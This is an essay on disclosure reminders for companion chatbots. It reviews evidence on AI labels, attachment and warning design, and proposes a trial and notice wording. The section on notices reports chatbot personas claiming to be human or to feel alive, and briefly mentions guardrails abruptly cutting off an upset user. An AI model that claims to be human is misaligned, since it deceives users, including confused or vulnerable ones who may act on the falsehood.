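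The AI label made almost no difference to how far people were persuaded. Those who saw it moved 13.1 points towards the campaign's position on a 100-point scale, compared with 12.6 for those who saw no label. They also felt about as warmly towards the chatbot, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 5.2 points either way. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, though 29.5% of those who saw no label falsely remembered seeing one. But 98–99% of each group knew they had been talking to an AI.

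This is good evidence for Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's claim that a notice may be useless to people who already know the chatbot isn't human. It is also slight evidence against their claim that a notice may hurt people, because the label didn't make the chatbot seem noticeably colder. But the participants exchanged only a few messages about public policy with a chatbot they had never used before. Nobody was relying on it for company, so there was little attachment or comfort for the label to reduce.

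The third group reacted differently. Seeing the instructions cut the chatbot's persuasive effect by about half, to 6.3 points, and people in this group rated it 5 points colder than did those who saw only the AI label. So a notice can change how people feel about a chatbot if it tells them something new. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that this effect may fade as people get used to the notice. That matters a lot for a reminder that appears every three hours.

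### Labels on comforting replies

Psychologists have run many more experiments on what happens when people learn that a kind message came from a machine. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak of the University of Southern California compared replies written by people and by AI, with labels that were sometimes false. The AI's replies generally made people feel more heard, but USC Marshall, the university's business school, reports that people felt less heard when they learned that a message came from AI. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and according to a summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people felt equally heard by humans and by AI when the labels were accurate.

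Later studies have found the same penalty. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people described an emotional situation and received a reply. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers labelled some as human-written. People found those replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The gap came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, which is mostly what companion chatbots offer.

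In the first of these studies, the gap in perceived empathy was 0.34 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary.) If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the "human" reply would give the higher rating about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study with a newer AI model and found a gap of 0.47 among 272 people. An experiment on medical advice, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, found a gap of 0.27. Advice credited to a human working with AI did no better than advice credited to AI alone.

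These gaps probably exaggerate a reminder's effect. Like the results of the confiding experiments, they come from changing what people believed about their partner, and a reminder wouldn't change that belief for most Replika users.

Companion users have also usually chosen to talk to an AI, so they seem to have less reason to be disappointed when reminded that it is one. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI. They then randomly assigned each person to one or the other, told them which it was, and had them chat for five minutes. Only people who had chosen AI rated its support as better than a human's.

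But not everyone who talks to a chatbot prefers it to a person. Shi and colleagues point out that isolated people may turn to AI because no human is available. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, concludes that people still prefer human empathy even though they sometimes rate the AI's words higher. If a chatbot is a person's second choice, a reminder may hurt more. People who prefer chatbots and people who would rather talk to a human might well react to reminders in opposite ways, but no published experiment has compared them.

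#### Why less comfort could support either side

If a reminder does make a companion chatbot's next reply feel less comforting, Assembly member Bores could call that a success. Users should become less attached if comfort is what draws them back, and someone who finds Replika a little hollow might phone her sister instead.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo could take the same result as evidence of harm. A user with no sister to phone loses some comfort and gains nothing, and she might spend longer with the chatbot to make up for it.

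Researchers would need to know what users do next to tell who is right, but the label experiments mostly end once people have rated the reply. These experiments also can't show how much the loss of comfort matters, because someone might feel slightly less heard and be fine an hour later.

### Changing the chatbot's manner

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the best experiment on attachment over time. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the same AI model and asked them to talk to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. To vary how much the versions encouraged people to form a relationship with them, the researchers added or subtracted a pattern in the model's internal calculations, a technique called steering. The warmest version joked,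 simulated emotions and claimed to have had experiences, while the coldest was formal and distant.

The warmer versions of the chatbot made people more attached. Compared with people who used the colder versions, those who used the warmer ones were about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and felt about 10 points more understood. Attachment peaked with a moderately warm chatbot, because people found the warmest one off-putting.

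Kirk and colleagues also checked whether people wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which they considered an early sign of dependency. About 23% of participants showed this pattern. Roughly one extra person showed it for every 23 who got a warm version of the chatbot instead of a cold one.

Everyone in the experiment knew they were talking to an AI, yet changing how the chatbot behaved changed how attached they became. The chatbot's behavior is therefore a more promising target for lawmakers than users' knowledge. New York's second law takes this approach with minors. Nobody in the experiment got a reminder, though, so the results don't show that reminders are useless.

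At the end of the month, participants could choose to say goodbye to their AI. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other versions. A cold response at an emotional moment may upset people, and a blunt legal notice could be one. But the coldest version had been distant for a month, whereas a notice would interrupt an otherwise warm companion.

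This experiment suggests that a short trial of reminders could mislead, because the warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. It also suggests that attachment and well-being don't always change together. After a month, the warmer versions had no detectable effect on emotional health or loneliness, even though people were more attached to them. A reminder might similarly reduce attachment without making anyone happier.

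### What gambling pop-ups can do

Gambling companies have interrupted their customers with messages for years. In *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up in a real-world setting* (2015), Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths studied a message that a gambling website showed players after 1,000 slot games in a row. They compared 800,000 sessions from when the site used a plain message with 800,000 from when the message also said that few people play for so long and that taking breaks often helps.

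Of the players who saw the plain message, 0.67% stopped at once, compared with 1.39% of those who saw the longer one. Wording seems to matter, though the researchers didn't assign the messages at random, and about 99% of players kept playing whichever message they saw. Experiments tend to give more encouraging results. *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies of such messages and found moderate effects on behaviour, but people playing for small stakes in a laboratory may find it easier to stop.

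People also get used to warnings quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in areas that process images dropped sharply the second time people saw the same warning, but dropped less when the warning's appearance kept changing. If reminders work like this, users will soon barely notice one that uses the same sentence every time, which would make it less useful but also less likely to hurt them.

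Gambling messages tell players something about their own behaviour that they may have lost track of, such as how long they have been playing. Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human is more like telling a gambler that this is a slot machine. California's reminder for minors is closer to the messages that researchers have tested because it also suggests taking a break.

Slot machines also don't comfort people by seeming to care about them, so the gambling research can suggest how often an interruption makes someone stop, but not whether it leaves a lonely person feeling worse.

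### A trial that would settle it

A good trial would recruit adults who already use a companion chatbot heavily, because newcomers, though easier to find, may not be attached enough for a reminder to affect them. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to use Replika or to a control group and found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. A trial of reminders should also recruit beyond fan forums. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* notes that most studies in this area have relied on small convenience samples or on users who volunteered.

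The trial would randomly divide these users into three groups:

- The first would get no reminders.
- The second would get a plain reminder that the chatbot is an AI and not a human.
- The third would get a supportive reminder, giving the same fact in a kinder way and suggesting where to find human company or help.

The researchers would measure attachment, loneliness, hours of use and distress before the trial, weekly during it, and some weeks after it ended. They would also ask at the start how many close friends and relatives each person has, because the argument against reminders is mainly about isolated people. Attachment might fall among people with plenty of friends while distress rose among people with none, and averaging everyone's results could hide both changes.

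Hours of use would be the easiest outcome to measure but the hardest to interpret. If a user goes from three hours a day to one, the researchers need to know whether she spent the other two hours with friends or alone in bed.

If isolated users became less attached without becoming lonelier or more distressed, lawmakers would be right. If they became more attached, that would support the researchers' argument that reminders deepen the bond. If they became more distressed, that would support the researchers' argument about sadness, and if this happened only with the plain reminder, the remedy would be better wording. If nothing changed, operators would have no reason to interrupt people with reminders.

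A fourth group would be worth the extra cost. Its members would see a message saying only that they had been chatting for three hours. Bores thinks reminders work by interrupting people. Without this group, the researchers couldn't tell whether any effect came from the interruption or from the words "not a human".

#### How many people would it need?

Trials of this kind conventionally aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. They also use a 5% two-sided test, which means that if reminders did nothing, the trial would still report an effect in either direction 5% of the time. These two choices correspond to the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula. For a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, each group needs

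2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*² people.

Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,570 people per group (15.7 ÷ 0.01). An effect of this size would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

For a harm that a person either suffers or doesn't, such as an episode of severe distress, the calculation uses the two rates. If reminders raised the rate from 1% to 1.5%, each group would need

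(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.015 × 0.985) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 7,700 people.

| Difference the trial should detect | People per group | Three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 standard deviations (the "AI" label in the first study by Rubin and colleagues) | 136 | 410 |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 1,570 | 4,710 |
| 0.05 standard deviations | 6,280 | 18,840 |
| A harm rising from 1% to 1.5% | 7,700 | 23,000 |
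| A harm rising from 0.1% to 0.15% | 78,000 | 235,000 |

An effect of 0.1 may be optimistic. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness slightly, with a coefficient of −0.10. If that figure is in standard deviations, as such coefficients often are, a reminder would need as large an effect as two weeks without AI to reach 0.1. But the participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so heavy companion users might react more strongly.

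Researchers can recruit fewer people if they adjust for how lonely each person was at the start. If loneliness before and after the trial had a correlation of 0.7, they would need about half as many people, or 800 per group instead of 1,570. This doesn't help much with rare harms, because few people will have suffered them before the trial.

Studying isolated users separately brings the required sample size back up. If a quarter of participants were isolated, each group would need about 6,280 people to include 1,570 isolated ones. Recruiting extra isolated users on purpose would be cheaper.

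New York's three-hour interval also makes a trial harder, because many participants would never see a reminder. If only one in ten ever chatted for three hours without stopping, an effect of 0.1 on those people would shrink to 0.01 across the whole group, and the trial would need 157,000 people per group. Researchers can avoid this by waiting until a user reaches the three-hour mark before deciding at random whether to show the reminder, so that the trial includes only people the law affects.

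#### How existing trials compare

The best-known long trial of ChatGPT, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), followed 981 people for 28 days. It divided them among nine conditions, with about 109 people in each, so it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two conditions only if the difference was at least about 0.38 standard deviations. Even the label effect in the first study by Rubin and colleagues was smaller than that.

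The trial found no significant effects of the conditions, but that doesn't rule out modest ones. If researchers instead split 981 people into just two equal groups, with and without reminders, they could detect a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations, but would still miss an effect of 0.1. People who used the chatbot more fared worse, but they chose how much to use it, so unhappiness may have led to the heavier use.

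A much larger trial has since shown that researchers can recruit that many participants. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Loneliness and depressive feelings rose in the group that talked to AI. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, the trial had 12,365 participants, half in each group.

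A reminder trial of that size could detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. It would have about a 70% chance of detecting a harm that rose from 1% to 1.5%. But asking people to use a chatbot is simpler than changing what it shows them. An independent team can't insert messages into Replika. The team could build its own companion app, but participants wouldn't have years of history with it.

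### Why the companies would have to help

Laestadius told WUWM that real-world data on reminders would have to come from people in emotional crisis who are using chatbots. A laboratory can't easily recreate that situation, and she said it would be hard to get ethical approval to study it. If researchers suspect that a message could make a suicidal person worse, an ethics board will hesitate to let them send it.

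Operators in several states will soon have to remind adults that a chatbot is not human, with no comparison group and nobody checking how users feel afterwards. A trial could be considerably safer. Kirk and colleagues had ethical approval, obtained participants' consent and monitored them continuously, although they studied the general population, not people in crisis. A trial of reminders could take the same precautions, keep every operator's crisis protocol running in all groups, and stop early if distress reached a preset level.

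Getting consent is also difficult, because telling people that they are joining a study of reminders that chatbots aren't human already reminds them of that. The researchers could describe it as a study of on-screen messages and explain the purpose afterwards, but an ethics board might want participants to know more beforehand, especially if some are vulnerable.

The chatbot companies could run the trial most easily, because they control what users see and already record what users do. Even the 23,000 people needed to study the 1% harm would be only about 0.1% of Character.AI's monthly users. Laestadius said ideally these companies would let researchers use their data and commit to disclosing the findings "regardless of what those are". OpenAI has already given outside researchers, Shi and colleagues, access to conversations from the 981-person trial.

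The commitment to publish matters because a company could lose from almost any result. If reminders reduce attachment, they probably also reduce use and revenue. If they cause distress, the company has evidence that something it showed users hurt them, though it could also use that evidence to lobby against the laws. Suppose twenty operators each tested a reminder that did nothing. On average, one would find an apparent effect by chance, and if only that operator published, the public would get the wrong answer. Registering the trial's plan in advance and letting outsiders analyse the data would make such selective publication much harder.

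The law also limits what companies can test. They could compare plain and supportive reminders in New York, but any group that gets no reminders would have to be adults in a state such as California.

The new state laws will also allow a rougher comparison, without random assignment. From 1 January 2027, researchers with access to usage data could check whether adults in Washington, who should start to see reminders, start using chatbots differently from adults in California, who mostly won't see them. But Washington's other rules for companion chatbots take effect on the same day, so any change might be due to those. And if operators show reminders to everyone in the country because that is simpler, researchers won't be able to compare adults who see them with adults who don't.

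## How should a chatbot tell people what it is?

New York's rule is already in force, so operators can't wait for a trial before they write their notices. The state laws mostly let them decide where to put a notice and how to word it.

### Why psychologists want notices

The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), which Laestadius and Campos-Castillo criticised, tells developers to "clearly and persistently disclose" that the user is talking to an AI and not a human.

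The psychologists' advisory warns that warm replies, flattery and personalised avatars encourage people to treat a chatbot as a person, and that this illusion of human connection can make them more likely to reveal sensitive information. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think nearly the opposite, that people confide in a chatbot because they know it's a machine. The advisory's own section on privacy gives some support to their view, since it says users may feel more privacy and less stigma when they confide in an AI than in a person.

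Some people may confide in a chatbot because it seems human, and others because it isn't. A reminder should make the first group confide less, but it might make the second group confide more. The advisory doesn't address this conflict, and it cites no study for its recommendation to disclose.

The advisory also warns that relationships with AI are one-sided "even if the user perceives otherwise". A notice that says only that the chatbot is not human leaves this out, so the psychologists' own reasons support a fuller notice.

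Prinstein (2025), the association's chief of psychology, gave a reason closer to Assembly member Bores's, telling a Senate subcommittee in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* that persistent disclosure "helps users maintain critical distance". On this view, even someone who knows a chatbot is not human might be a little more sceptical with the notice in front of them.

A permanent label is also persistent, so an operator could use one to follow the association's advice on disclosure and still avoid much of what Laestadius and Campos-Castillo object to.

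### How often, and when?

An opening notice reaches users before they have typed anything painful, and those who already know they are talking to a chatbot lose only a few seconds reading it. It does little for someone who misses it, as Thongbue Wongbandue may have done when Billie's first messages pushed Meta's notice off the screen. A permanent label would stay in view, though people stop noticing labels. Repeated reminders are harder to miss and interrupt the user, which is a reason to use them if Bores is right that interruptions weaken attachment. Otherwise, a legible permanent label would probably have most of the same benefit with less risk.

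Operators also have to decide when to repeat a reminder. Reminders at fixed intervals are easy for an operator to build and for an attorney general to check, but their timing doesn't depend on what the user is talking about. An operator could instead send a reminder in response to what the user says, such as a proposal to visit the chatbot. The American Psychological Association wants researchers to look for the "specific conversational patterns or moments" when dependency is most likely to form, so that developers can intervene then.

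Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect reminders to do less harm when a conversation is less emotionally charged, which suggests pausing them while it is intense. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) quotes a user who had shown an AI strong emotion and run into its safety guardrails. The user said that the AI rejects you and "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people". A refusal to talk is harsher than a reminder the user can dismiss, but a person in that state may not feel much difference.

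#### Would the operator know when to pause?

In a made-up example, 1,000 conversations reach the point where a reminder is due, and 50 of them are emotionally intense. The operator's software correctly classifies 90% of the intense conversations and 90% of the calm ones, so it pauses the reminder in 45 intense conversations and, by mistake, in 95 calm ones. About two thirds of the pauses are mistakes, but they do little harm because most of those users just see the reminder later.

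The 45 correct pauses are more worrying. If 10 of the 50 people in intense conversations are confused about what they are talking to, the software would spare 36 informed users a reminder that might sadden them, but it would also withhold that reminder from nine confused users. The delay might not matter for most of those nine, but it could do more harm than all the sadness avoided if one of them was about to catch a train to meet the chatbot.

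Distress and confusion can easily occur together. In an American Psychological Association survey reported by epocrates, a service for clinicians, 36% of psychologists whose patients used chatbots socially or for mental health had seen patients become dependent on one, and 15% reported distorted thinking or delusions in patients.

An operator could reduce the problem by pausing only the timed reminder. If the user asked whether the chatbot was human, or made plans to meet it, the chatbot would still say at once that it wasn't human. But the software has to recognise these moments, and people don't always speak plainly. Sewell Setzer's talk of coming "home", for example, hinted at danger. Maurich Novelli and colleagues cite research in which language models were more likely to miss danger when users only hinted at it.

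New York's law lets operators time reminders for calm moments, but only by sending them early, because it requires the notice "at least every three hours". Software could watch for a calm moment from, say, the two-hour mark and show the reminder then. If none came, the operator would still have to send it at three hours. Lawmakers could allow real pauses by letting operators delay a reminder by up to an hour, while still requiring a truthful answer to any direct question.

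### Should the notice come from the companion?

If the companion itself delivers the notice, the user will almost certainly read it, but it may sound as if the companion is pulling away. Putting the notice in a separate box under the operator's name would avoid this.

A notice outside the chat has a different weakness, because the companion can contradict it. Character.AI's disclaimer tells users that they are chatting with an AI and should "treat everything it says as fiction", according to a copy made in July 2026 by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies. But Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, warns that the service's companions may claim to be real despite such disclaimers.

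Some companion chatbots still claimed to be human last month. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips reports asking several of them whether they were human. One Character.AI persona answered "Yes, I am", and another, playing Oscar Wilde, said it was "quite human, I assure you". A chatbot on Nastia, a rival service, said it was "not quite human" but felt "very much alive".

A careful reader could reconcile Character.AI's disclaimer with its personas by treating a persona's claim to be human as fiction. Someone as confused as Wongbandue probably couldn't. Nastia's answer is arguably worse for a different kind of user, because it corrects the belief that a human is typing but encourages the belief that the chatbot has feelings.

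A user who asks during a role-play whether the chatbot is human may only be playing. Anthropic's published constitution for its chatbot Claude tells it never to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, even when it is playing a character. But sincerity is hard to judge from three typed words. When in doubt, it seems better to tell the truth, because a truthful answer would only briefly interrupt a player's immersion, while a confused person might act on a false one. The chatbot could answer in one plain sentence and then offer to go back to the story.

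#### Notices that companies already show

Some companies also interrupt long sessions voluntarily. Character.AI announced in late 2024 that all users would get a reminder after an hour of chatting, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. In August 2025 OpenAI began suggesting breaks to people in long ChatGPT sessions. Both measures are based on time spent chatting, and neither has to tell users that the chatbot isn't human. They fit Bores's theory well and avoid the message that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think might hurt users.

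Character.AI's notices may not last, because the company is bankrupt and selling its platform. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names the winning bidder as Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. The buyer promises to maintain Character.AI's "high safety and privacy standards", but the announcement doesn't mention the disclaimer or the hourly alert. A court will hold a hearing on the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around 31 December.

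The new owner will have to keep some notice, because New York's rule applies whoever owns the app. But no state law in force or due to take effect in 2027 appears to require hourly alerts for adults, so the owner could drop those.

### What should the notice say?

A bare statement that the chatbot is not human is short and true, and it doesn't require guessing what the user needs, but most users learn nothing from it.

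Operators could also tell people what the chatbot can't do. The American Psychological Association wants disclaimers to say that the tool cannot replace care from a qualified professional. Maurich Novelli and colleagues would go further and present chatbots as tools, not companions, in their design and marketing as well as in notices. They argue that seeing a chatbot as a companion leads people to expect a reciprocity it can't provide. Chatbots that people understand as limited tools could still help with journaling or tracking symptoms. A national trial found that a chatbot designed for mental health reduced depression and anxiety.

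But the trial tested a particular chatbot and didn't show that calling a chatbot a tool protects anyone. Their paper interprets existing research and doesn't test notices. It also acknowledges that unhealthy reliance can grow out of purely practical use, such as asking for technical help. Someone who starts out treating a chatbot as a tool may therefore not continue to.

A company would also struggle to present its chatbot as a tool in a notice while selling it as something else. Character.AI markets its product as "AI that feels alive", according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. If a company advertised its chatbot this way but showed a notice every three hours calling it a tool, the contradiction would mostly confuse people.

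Another option is to point users towards other people. *The Learning Scientists' AI and Adolescent Well-Being* summarizes an earlier American Psychological Association advisory on teenagers.

The Learning Scientists describe suggestions to seek human contact and regular reminders as alternative examples of a safeguard, so an operator could offer the suggestions without the reminders.

Suggesting that someone seek human support can also hurt. Telling someone to call a friend is unkind if they have no friends, and one of the Character.AI and Replika users in the study by Nguyen and colleagues was upset when her chatbot recommended a therapist she couldn't afford. Help that is free and available at the time of the chat is safer to suggest.

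Operators could also disclose who can read users' messages. When Character.AI is sold, the new owner will receive adults' accounts and chat histories. Forty attorneys general had asked for conditions on how a buyer may treat user data, but Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the draft contract. Many users would want to know this before confiding, and they can't take back what they have already said, so it belongs in the opening notice.

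### Should minors get a stricter rule?

The case for notices is stronger for children because more of them are likely to mistake a chatbot for a person. Prinstein told the Senate that toddlers are unlikely to recognise that a chatbot isn't human. He recommended persistent disclosure partly to help their caregivers, who can read a notice that a toddler can't.

*How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being* (Gallagher, 2025) quotes the association's warning that teenagers may struggle to tell a chatbot's simulated empathy from "genuine human understanding". A 16-year-old can know that Replika is software and still make this mistake, so showing a "not a human" notice more often may not help much. A stricter rule for teenagers would make more sense if it also changed the notice's wording or the chatbot's behaviour, as well as how often the notice appears.

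Any rule for minors also needs a way to identify them. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, opposes age checks for everyone. It proposes letting parents mark a device as a child's, so that apps receive a signal without collecting more personal information. However, this would protect only children whose parents turn the signal on.

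People over 18 can be vulnerable too. Prinstein defines adolescence as roughly ages 10 to 25, and Wongbandue was 76. A rule that covers only minors avoids interrupting adults who know they are talking to a chatbot, but confused adults must rely on the opening notice and on the chatbot answering truthfully.

### What could protect people without reminders?

Banning chatbots from claiming to be human would help confused users when they ask, and would barely affect anyone else. Some people would lose the pleasure of a fully convincing human character, which seems a minor drawback. The ban has no effect on someone who never asks, so it works best alongside a permanent label.

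Crisis protocols are even easier to defend, because they respond to what a person has said rather than to the time. The American Psychological Association wants chatbots to immediately give contact details for human help when they detect a risk of suicide. Ambrose advises lawmakers against relying on warning labels or regulating time limits, but still wants them to address children's conversations about suicide. People who disagree about reminders can therefore agree on crisis protocols. But these protocols depend on detecting the risk, and they will miss some hints.

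Limits on manipulative design would restrict how a chatbot behaves, and the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues found that a chatbot's behaviour can affect how attached people become. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review of research, reports higher confidence that humanlike cues and responsiveness encourage people to confide than it does about dependency and emotional manipulation. It describes those two harms as documented in some users but needing stronger long-term evidence.

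Some limits would be painful. The association wants developers to limit a chatbot's memory so that it doesn't create the illusion of a continuous relationship. But Namvarpour and colleagues note that forgotten details can feel like a disruption to the relationship, and recommend letting users control the memory instead. Limiting memory from the start seems much safer than wiping the memory of a companion that someone has known for three years.

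#### Gentler endings

Companies could also make it easier for users to leave a chatbot. Poonsiriwong and colleagues searched about 308,000 posts from five Reddit communities for accounts of losing an AI companion. Users who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure than those whose companion the company changed or removed. Users who thought a change was reversible often got stuck trying to fix it.

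Choosing to leave can also be painful. One married father deleted an app in which a female knight protected him, because he was spending more and more time in that world. He knew she was "just lines of code" but still felt broken. Users who choose to leave may also be more ready to do so, which could partly explain why they feel more closure.

Giving users advance notice helps only to a limited extent. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors about four weeks ahead and cut their time in stages, starting at two hours a day (Fortune, 2025). Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that several users still described the ban as "absolute hell". The researchers propose companions with a lifespan users know from the start, and endings that direct people towards human relationships. Nobody has yet shown that these designs reduce grief.

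On an ordinary night, a gentle ending might just mean that the companion says goodnight warmly and doesn't try to keep the user talking. This wouldn't interrupt anyone and would be worth doing even if reminders turned out to work.

### A message for a lonely adult

A hypothetical woman in New York lives alone and has been talking to her companion chatbot, Leo, for two hours about her divorce. She is crying and says that Leo is the only one who listens. She saw the opening notice, and she hasn't mentioned suicide or asked what Leo is.

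The law doesn't require another notice for an hour. Following Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, the operator could hold back the reminder for now and offer only help, in a box outside the chat:

> **From the company that runs this app:** If you'd like to talk to a person tonight, you can call or text 988 at any hour. You don't have to be suicidal. Your chat will still be here.

The operator would then show the required notice at the next calm moment, or at three hours if none came:

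> **From the company that runs this app:** Leo is an AI program. You are not communicating with a human. You can carry on chatting, or call or text 988 if you'd like to talk to a person.

The second message keeps the statute's words, "not communicating with a human", because a friendlier paraphrase might create a legal risk for little benefit. It leaves out the sentence about emotion from bill A6767 because she could read it as denying that Leo ever cared. It also doesn't suggest that Leo exists somewhere she can't reach.

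| Choice | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Saying that Leo is not human | New York law; there is no good evidence that it reduces attachment |
| Offering help from a person | Expert advice to provide crisis contacts; nobody has tested it in a reminder |
| Using a box in the company's name | A guess, based on users' distress when chatbots fell out of role |
| Waiting for a calm moment | A guess, based on Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's reasoning |
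| Leaving out Leo's lack of feelings | A guess; it may spare her sadness but leave a false belief in place |
| Saying that she can carry on | A guess; it may reassure her or keep her up until 3 a.m. |
| Changing the box's appearance each time | Brain scans of people viewing security warnings; nobody has tested it with companions |

Bores would probably dislike the reassurance that she can carry on, because he wants the reminder to interrupt her. An operator that agrees with him could suggest a break instead. It is also unclear whether that would get her to bed or make her feel dismissed.

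Some changes to the story would make the right response clear. If she asked whether Leo was real, the chatbot should tell her the truth immediately, however upset she was. If she talked about killing herself or going to join Leo, the crisis protocol should take over at once, and the chatbot should stop playing a character.
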